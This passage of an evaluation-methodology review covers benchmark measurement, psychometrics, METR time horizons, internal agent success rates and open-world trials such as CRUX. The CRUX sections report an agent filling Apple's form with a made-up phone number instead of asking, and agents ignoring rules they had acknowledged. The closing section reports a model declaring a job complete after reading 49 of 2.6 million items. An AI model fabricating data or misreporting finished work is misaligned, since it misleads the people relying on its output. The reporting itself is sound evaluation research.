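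Jo and Wilson's more serious worry is that all these theories treat errors as random. That is reasonable for a student who loses concentration, but a model's errors change systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the preceding conversation. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, often written by the same few people, so repeating the question does not average out the effect of its wording. Evaluators can use several wordings, but then they have to assume that the effects of those wordings cancel out.

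Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven small open models and eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The theories disagreed more about what the models were good at. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to the list of skills, their estimates of the models' social reasoning rose substantially, because they could attribute failures at recommending films to a lack of knowledge.

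They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether another plausible theory leads to the same conclusion. The objection that developers need quick yardsticks, not theories, is fair for a developer's internal comparisons but not for public claims about reasoning. A harder problem is that the richer theories require more guesswork. Researchers drew the map of skills in this experiment themselves, and it could still be wrong after being written down.

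### Order without distances

People also use scores to say how much better one model is than another, which requires a particular kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, distances also have meaning, so going from 10 to 20 °C is the same increase as going from 20 to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. Ten metres is twice as long as five, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

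Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores are a ratio scale for correct answers but only a rough ordinal scale for capability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 has 50 per cent more correct answers than one who gets 4, and is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50 per cent better. The last few points on an autopilot benchmark may make the difference between a useless system and a safe one, while the first few may matter most on a benchmark of making scientific discoveries.

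Statistical models do not remove the problem. Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into a single index with a formula much like the one from item response theory:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve. The curve determines the distances. With α equal to 1, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.4 units of capability, and a rise from 89 to 99 per cent is 2.5 units. If σ were a straight line, the two rises would be equal. Lewis notes that when Epoch tried a straight line that flattens at both ends, it fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve did. The data therefore do not settle which distances are right.

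Time horizons are measured in minutes, but equal differences in minutes may not mean equal differences in capability. METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. If each doubling counts as an equal step, Opus 4.6 added 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 between a one-minute horizon and that of Opus 4.5. Lewis leans towards doublings because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, but knows of no measurement that would settle the question.

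The same uncertainty affects claims that progress has sped up. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both rose faster from about 2024. Lewis finds that the benchmarks in Epoch's index released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and suspects that the new tests account for some of the apparent acceleration. The formula corrects for sharper tests only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

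Lewis's argument counts against statements such as "twice as capable", but differences between scores still have meaning in a test's own units. If a firm's old model missorted 10 per cent of its security alerts and the new one missorts 5 per cent, the staff have half as many mistakes to correct. The ranking of two models, however, is less reliable than Lewis's account may suggest, because it can change with the mix of subjects, as in the MMLU example, or with the harness, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

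### Whether human psychometrics applies to models

Most of these methods come from the study of people, and Sühr and colleagues object that human tests lose their meaning when a language model takes them. To compare two groups, a test needs measurement invariance: members of both groups with the same level of a trait must have the same chances of giving each answer. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

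where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait, y is its level and g is the group. Among people, passing the bar exam goes along with knowing better than to cite imaginary cases. Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI tool had generated.

The clearest failures of invariance involve personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models took a standard personality questionnaire and tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Such answers can look human on average. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on an ordinary statement and 2 on a reversed one, for an average of 3. Human averages on one such test range from about 2.9 to 3.7.

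Questionnaires detect some differences between models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between them. But models may not differ along the same dimensions as people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, argues that the assumptions behind factor analysis do not hold for language models.

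These results apply only partly to tests of ability. A personality questionnaire asks models to describe themselves, whereas a mathematics problem has a correct answer, and a model that solves it has solved it regardless of how it works internally. A benchmark score is therefore still a lower bound on how well the model can do the benchmark's tasks. But a model that can do those tasks may lack the other abilities that people who can do them usually have.

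Kearns describes one attempt to test that inference. Ilić and Gignac sorted leaderboard tasks into the categories of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. They could not get those categories to fit acceptably for 591 models, and ended up with one general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Freiesleben nevertheless recommends this theory as a starting point, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the designers intend. Researchers can revise the theory as results come in, and they can give hundreds of tests to one model far more easily than to one human volunteer. When theory and results conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if the theory's defenders can always blame the benchmark, no result can refute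 the theory. Sühr and colleagues want predictions that would be surprising if the theory were false. A correlation between two supposed tests of intelligence would not be surprising, because both scores may simply rise with the amount of computing used in training.

The two sides disagree more about where to start than about method. Sühr and colleagues also want to use nomological networks and factor analysis, but for traits defined for AI models from the outset. They concede that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be, or whether one model counts as an individual or a population.

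Experiments on a single model avoid some of these difficulties and don't require a population of models or a theory of human intelligence. Evaluators can reorder the options in a question, change its wording or give the model extra training, then rerun the test with no risk that the model remembers the first attempt.

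## How far a score predicts performance on other tasks

Most people who consult a benchmark care about tasks that are not in it. For example, a hospital manager who reads that a model is good at programming may wonder whether it could write discharge letters. How well benchmark scores can predict this depends on how much of such work benchmarks sample directly, and on how closely performance on one kind of task correlates with performance on another.

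### How much work the benchmarks cover

In October 2026, Mercor used a language model to match each item in 29 benchmarks to tasks in O*NET, the US labour department's catalogue of jobs. O*NET lists 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations, such as drafting contracts or supervising legal assistants. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts a task as covered if at least five items match it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5 per cent of the total, and 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one covered task.

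Coverage is very uneven. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 5 of the 7 legal ones, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. The benchmarks cover much of what lawyers do but hardly anything that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although Mercor classes the work of all three as similarly exposed to AI.

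Even a covered occupation may have had little testing. The 208 occupations average between four and five covered tasks each, whereas the average O*NET occupation has about 20 tasks. Five items are also too few to measure performance on a task precisely. If a model gets all five right, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is above about 55 per cent (0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, from the same algebra as for a run of failures).

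Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps in public tests, because it supplies AI developers with benchmarks, evaluation environments and datasets, according to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*. The map also understates coverage, as its own page explains. The 29 benchmarks are not a complete list, and Mercor capped the number in each job family. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered and those made up of questions rather than work tasks, which would exclude a nursing exam. Mercor's estimate that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage has the same weaknesses, and it relies on a language model's guesses about how long people spend on each task.

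The general direction is probably still right. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a separate project that maps agent benchmarks to jobs, found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4 per cent of employment is in other fields.

### One number for many benchmarks

Low coverage would matter less if scores on the covered tasks predicted performance on the others. A model's scores on several tasks do give a fair idea of how it will perform on another. In Kearns's leaderboard data, models that scored higher on one task tended to score higher on every other task.

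The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses this tendency to give each model a single number. It starts from a table of benchmark scores with many gaps, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Software then fits a capability C for each model and a difficulty D and sharpness α for each benchmark, all together, so that the S-shaped formula σ(α(C − D)) matches the known scores as closely as possible.

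This links models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have α equal to 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73 per cent on the first benchmark, so its capability is 1. A second model scores 88 per cent on the first benchmark and 50 per cent on the second, so its capability is 2 and the second benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A new model, tested only on the second benchmark, scores 73 per cent, so its capability is 3. The fit then predicts that the new model would score 95 per cent on the first benchmark.

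A prediction based on a single score is only as good as the assumption that one number captures everything relevant about a model. The assumption works well for models that are far apart in ability. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, and such pairs produce much of the correlation between benchmarks. That correlation is little help to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month, which may have nearly equal index values but different strengths.

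An index is also limited in how well it predicts performance on kinds of task it doesn't include. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have put particular effort into these subjects, where software can check answers automatically and the results can be used in training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though it had too little early data to be sure. It warns that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up.

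### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt argues that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to new data better than the scores themselves do. The clearest case comes from image recognition, where researchers in 2019 built a new test set for ImageNet, then the field's main benchmark, by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Harder pictures would lower every model's accuracy but leave the better models ahead.

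Rankings of language models agree less well, but in an experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, giving the models equal practice before the test brought the rankings much closer together. Without equal practice, a ranking can fail to hold even on new tasks of the same kind. GDPval is a partly public set of realistic office tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor has extended GDPval with private tasks and lists scores on both sets.

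| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 goes from last to first, and six of the ten pairs of models change order. Four of those pairs include Fable 5, which trailed every other model by about 6 points or more on the public tasks. The remaining two changes mean little, because only 1.5 points separated the other four models on those tasks.

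Unequal practice could explain this. If the other developers had trained more on tasks like the public ones, their models would lose more on new tasks. That would fit Hardt's view that models need equal practice before anyone compares them. But someone who has only the public leaderboard can't tell who practised. The private tasks may also be harder or reward different strengths. Mercor sells material of this kind. Whatever the cause, a score of 85 per cent on the public tasks was a poor predictor of the score on the new ones.

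### Six problems on one budget

Most benchmarks give a model one problem at a time, each with its own token budget. In practice, several tasks may have to share one budget, and the model has to decide which to attempt and when to give up. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can solve problems separately can also divide a budget among them.

The study used 300 problems each from olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning, arranged into 50 six-problem contests per subject. Each contest has three problems that models usually solve with little writing, two that take more and one that takes a great deal. In half the tests, the model worked without tools and had a limited number of tokens. In the rest, it could run commands and had a limited number of actions. The limit was either 20 or 80 per cent of what the same model used without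 one, so it was no tighter for a wordy model than for a concise one.

The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budgets, five times at each. From these results they calculated the best way to divide each contest's budget, and how many problems the model would then be expected to solve. The "gap ratio" is the share of that number the model lost by dividing the budget itself:

gap ratio = (best division − actual result) / best division.

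A model that could have solved four problems but solved three has a gap ratio of 25 per cent.

The main results cover six models in 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting. The best division of tokens among the problems beat the model's own division in 71 combinations and tied in one. With the looser budget and no tools, three of the six models would have done better by giving each problem a sixth of the tokens. Under the tight budget, models most often missed a solvable problem because they had used too many tokens on others. Under the looser budget, they more often stopped after making partial progress.

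General ability did not account for these differences. Among models within two points of each other on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks, the largest difference in gap ratio was 60.6 percentage points. Some gap is inevitable because the best division uses hindsight that no model has during a contest. But every model faces the same disadvantage, so hindsight is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models with similar composite scores.

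A better harness might close part of the gap. Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested three models with simple fixed rules for dividing the budget. At least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of nine cases, but no rule was best in every subject. A buyer who plans to give an agent a queue of jobs therefore needs to test it on a queue.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt to express scores in a unit that means something outside the test. METR collects tasks in software and research, and has skilled people do many of them to find out how long each takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are

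p / (1 − p) = (h / t)<sup>b</sup>,

where p is the probability of success, h is the time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even and the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and b is 1. Its odds of success on one-hour tasks are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. On 16-hour tasks it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If b were 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon would be only 15 minutes. The four hours measure how long the work takes a person, not how long the model works, and the model can still fail at some shorter tasks.

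METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much time-horizon results depend on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR chose both sets, largely from the same source, and most of the tasks were in both, so a collection from another line of work could easily change the figures further.

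The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the new collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, and that counting people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

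The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. If the factor grows with task length, the doubling time would change. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible cause of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

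However, each doubling may not be an equally large step. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

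### Work that software can check and work that needs judgement

METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks and some that are harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software and have checkable answers. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

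Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues do find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference is in how well models perform and perhaps in how fast they improve.

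One likely reason for the difference is that tasks that can be checked automatically suit both benchmarks and training. Developers can have a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reinforce the attempts that pass. They can't do this as easily for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. As a result, models have had the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark, and a trend fitted to those tasks will tend to overestimate how well models do on others.

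The 27-hour figure is still evidence of what the models can do on long, well-specified software tasks, including many that no benchmark contains. It gives little indication of how long a task they can handle when nobody has written down what a good result looks like. The failures on judgement tasks are also limited evidence, since a better harness or clearer guidance about what METR's researchers value might have produced useful designs.

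### Success rates inside the companies

Companies that use their own agents can count how often the agents succeed at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) does this for the coding agents its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the rates for tasks in two bands of estimated human effort. A task counts as a success if the agent finished it without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that put the middle of each band into METR's formula.

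| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much larger gaps and concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about current AI. Naam compares horizons at an 80 per cent success rate and includes Google's internal figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, first issued in October. For the best models at the start of September, Naam estimates a METR horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

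Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement, which adds the uncertainty of that conversion. The figure is also suspiciously high. METR's November update found about the same horizon for public models at the easier standard of 50 per cent, and an 80 per cent horizon is normally several times shorter. Much of the factor of 133 may therefore come from the reconstruction.

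The choice of 80 per cent also matters a great deal in the OpenAI data. Between March and October, the implied 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months. The implied 80 per cent horizon grew by less than a third, because agents had become much better at long tasks while still failing some short ones. The 80 per cent figures are extrapolated from only two bands, but October's is close to the 12 minutes that follow from Naam's ratio.

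Short tasks can fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Suppose 15 per cent of requests are impossible as stated, perhaps because the agent has no access to a file or the researcher left out a requirement. To reach 80 per cent overall, the agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest. METR removes or repairs such tasks when it finds them, but a company's records include them. Including them lowers the company's figure, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with real requests needs to count them.

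The two sets of figures also define success differently. METR has a program or reviewer mark each finished attempt. In OpenAI's figures, an agent gets no credit for a task if a researcher steps in, even if it would have finished without help. But work that passes METR's checks may still need changes before anyone can use it, as the maintainers found with patches for SWE-bench Verified.

Task lengths may not be comparable either. OpenAI's bands are estimates of human effort. If they are based on someone who already knows the company's code, a job counted as one hour might take a newcomer four. METR's testers have relevant skills, but the tasks are new to them. Such a difference could account for part of a twelvefold gap without any difference in what the agents can do.

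The average success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents more monitoring to do, the overall rate would rise with no change in the model. Researchers also delegate harder work as agents improve, so the success rate can stay flat while the model gets better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of September 2026 describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. Sorting the tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in the mix.

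In that September report, OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, because a system can complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail at many that would take hours. The two horizons also measure different things. METR's figures are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks under known conditions. The internal figures give a better idea of how much unsupervised work OpenAI got from its agents, but they cover only its own models and the jobs its staff chose to delegate.

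Neither set gives much reason to expect the same rate in another office. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 of coding-agent computing a day. An ordinary firm will spend far less, and its staff will know less about directing an agent.

### A good answer once and a good answer every time

Performance also has to carry over when the same task is repeated or the same question is reworded, and a score from one try per question does not show whether it will. A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly on a single try may score lower if an evaluator gives credit only for questions it gets right five times out of five.

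Suppose a model scores 97 per cent on a benchmark, and an evaluator then asks every question five times and counts it as correct only if all five answers are right. The score stays at 97 per cent if the model always fails the same 3 per cent of questions, but falls to 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 86 per cent, if the model has an independent 3 per cent chance of failing each question on each try. A fall of that size would mean that many of the errors were on questions the model could also get right. The evaluator can learn more about everyday use by rewording the questions between tries, but part of any fall may then come from harder wording.

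How much consistency a user needs depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the model's output is checked. A mathematician who wants one correct proof, and has a program to check it, can run the model many times and throw away the failures. So can an attacker looking for a single flaw in a company's software. But a clinic that sends out 200 of a model's letters a day unread would send about six with errors if 97 per cent were correct. If the errors are scattered across all kinds of letter, staff cannot avoid them by not using the model for certain kinds.

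## What fixed tests miss about learning and improvising

Benchmarks normally start a model afresh for each task, and for each repeated attempt at the same question, so it begins the hundredth task in the same state as the first. The average score describes the model's work in actual use only if the tasks there are also independent of one another and the model is as capable on the last as on the first.

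The assumption is convenient, because evaluators can run the tasks in any order or all at once. It is also true of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed afterwards. But an agent also uses the text in front of it, the files it has saved and the tools it has written, and these change as it works. Most agent benchmarks leave out these changes. They evaluate each task in isolation, according to *AgentStream* (2026), and generally treat the model as a "fixed policy", an unchanging rule for choosing actions, according to *S3Gym* (2026).

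An agent that spends a week in an accounts department might read the manuals, keep notes on difficult suppliers, write a script for a recurring job and drop a plan that is not working. By Friday it may be better at the work than it was on Monday, or worse if it wrote down something false on Monday and has relied on it since.

### Learning and error over a long job

Suppose an agent has to process 20 invoices in an unfamiliar format and has a 20 per cent chance of getting the first one right. If a benchmark resets the agent after every invoice, it will get about 4 of the 20 right. Now suppose the agent keeps notes, and each invoice it handles cuts its chance of failure by a tenth. Its chance of failing on the nth invoice is 0.8 × 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>, which falls to 11 per cent by the twentieth. The expected number of correct invoices is

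20 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.

A test of component skills before the job began would have shown that the agent usually could not read the format. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may pick up a missing skill in the same way during a dangerous task.

Errors can build up in the same way. Suppose every step of a job has to be right, and an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will complete a 100-step job about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>) and a 500-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that makes errors at the same rate but notices and repairs nine in ten of them will complete the 100-step job 90 per cent of the time and the 500-step job 61 per cent. If an agent's early mistakes cause later ones, so that its chance of error climbs steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over 100 steps, it will finish 13 per cent of the time.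 All three agents would score 99 per cent on a benchmark made up of single steps.

This can happen in large software projects. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler passed 99 per cent of a standard set of tests and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. But once the code reached around 100,000 lines, the agents' fixes began to break parts that had worked before.

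### Whether agents learn on the job

Epoch AI measures learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. The test uses a part of the game that has up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 plays, although they could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of the plays counted. They tried few of the possible decks, even though the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also lost 2.1 cards per round to "fatigue", the game's form of damage, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

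A high score after ten plays does not prove that a model learned anything, because it might have scored as well at the start. Epoch AI therefore added a separate control run in which the model has only two plays and knows that both count. The learning score is the model's best result in the last two plays of a long run minus its best result in the control run. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, also includes control runs, in which the agent cannot keep what it stored earlier.

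Learning scores on the board game were close to zero or negative in July. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra plays in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit argued that the test still held models back, partly because the harness doesn't warn them before compressing their history. Epoch AI kept that feature because it wants to know how well models cope with it, so the learning scores are also lower bounds.

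Practice on longer tasks brings larger gains. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research team gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, office work and other fields. Human experts needed an estimated 57 hours per task on average. Agents could run their own checks and submit work for marking against hidden criteria, which gave them feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far closely followed the curve

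S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub> / t)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the time spent, S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time the agent takes to reach half of it and β is how steep the rise is. Suppose the ceiling is 60 points, t<sub>mid</sub> is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has 20 points after one hour and 51 after twelve, so a one-hour test would miss most of what it could achieve in a day. The curve says little about any single task, because individual runs had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

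The Seed team found that one continuous run did better than independent restarts, so the agents were benefiting from their earlier work. The best-so-far score alone wouldn't show this, because it would also rise if an agent kept trying and learned nothing. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found that ten short attempts beat one long one on medical conversations and expert questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that EdgeBench tasks take hours and return detailed feedback, so an agent loses more by starting again.

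### Evaluations in the open world

Benchmark designers can let a model learn over several tasks, but they still decide in advance what the tasks are and what counts as success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent takes on a long, untidy piece of real work and people study closely what it does. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- openness: whether the agent deals with real users, services or platforms, or stays in a sandbox;
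- complexity and duration: whether the work would take a person days or weeks;
- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to examine each one closely;
- human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test;
- method of evaluation: whether the findings come mainly from reading the agent's logs.

An evaluation need not meet all five. Carlini's compiler counts as an open-world evaluation although the agents worked in a sandbox.

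Such trials are meant to show what an agent can do under favourable conditions. An agent that could otherwise finish a job may get stuck at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. A person can solve it so that the agent can continue, but doing this would be impractical over hundreds of benchmark runs.

The main weakness of these trials is the small number of runs. One success in one attempt shows that the work is possible, but at 95 per cent confidence it shows only that the success rate is above 5 per cent. Two runs with the same agent may differ more than runs with two different agents, so the trials are a poor way to rank models. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much of the result is its own work. Experts have to judge the work, and even they may miss things in logs of hundreds of millions of tokens. An agent that repeats the task a year later may also find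 a solution that someone has since posted online.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of these evaluations called CRUX. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a published privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness for long-running work. It had its own Mac and email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. The team first made two dry runs, without really submitting the app, to find faults in the set-up.

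In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but the agent was not at fault in four of those cases. The OpenClaw software crashed once, and the other three resulted from Apple's ban on simulated clicks in security dialogs and the requirement that a human approve the release. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find the login details that the team had given it earlier, but when someone prompted it to reuse them, it searched its files, found a saved access key and carried on. An automatic benchmark that allowed no help might well have recorded a failure when the software crashed.

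The logs showed behavior that the outcome alone would not have revealed. While the agent waited for Apple's review, it checked the status every few minutes, which cost $35 an hour. Without being told to save money, it handed the checks to subagents (helper copies with less to read) and shortened its daily notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. The whole run cost about $1,000, including $25 for building and submitting the app.

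The agent also entered a made-up phone number in Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It didn't ask the team for a number, although it had asked them about the login details. The team had told the agent that it was in a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple approved the app despite the fake number, a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. The approval is good evidence that an agent can get through Apple's process almost alone, but weak evidence that it does the work well. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because someone could set up such an agent once and use it to flood the store with apps.

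### Six days of research

Improvising mattered more in the second CRUX experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

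The agents improvised well when something broke. One diagnosed and fixed four rented machines that kept crashing, and later caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to overturn its main result. They were much worse at changing the direction of the research. Both started with ideas that the human authors thought reasonable, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a seventh, and wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design could not exist. A reviewing subagent rejected draft after draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

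The agents also ignored rules they had earlier acknowledged about how long to explore before writing, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such rules when the harness condensed their history. An hour-long test would seldom provoke this kind of failure.

These failures are limited evidence of what the models cannot do. The evidence covers two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. To check whether the OpenClaw harness had caused the problems, the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Most of the same problems recurred, which makes OpenClaw a less likely cause.

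### Stopping early and running out

One set-up spent its budget too slowly and the other too quickly. The Claude agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied such misjudgements on a larger scale in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave agents 2.6 to 5.6 million items to process. In one task, each item paired a shopper's search with a product, and the agents had to sort the pairs by how well they matched. Having Claude Opus 5 read every pair would have cost an estimated $17,273. The agents had ten hours and 5 million tokens, far too few for that, so they had to build something cheaper, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program.

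Scores on single items did not predict which models could do this. When extracting facts from product listings one at a time, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full set, Terra's solutions averaged 0.41 and Sonnet's 0.15. In one of the best results, Opus 5 kept 82 per cent of its item-by-item score on the search task for $26.

Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, for a total of 60 runs. In 21 runs the agent used up its tokens, eight times without delivering a complete set of answers. In other runs the agent stopped far too soon. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file of 2.6 million items, received the first 49 lines and a message explaining how to read on, and concluded that there were only 49 items. It answered those and reported that the job was complete with about 99 per cent of its tokens left.

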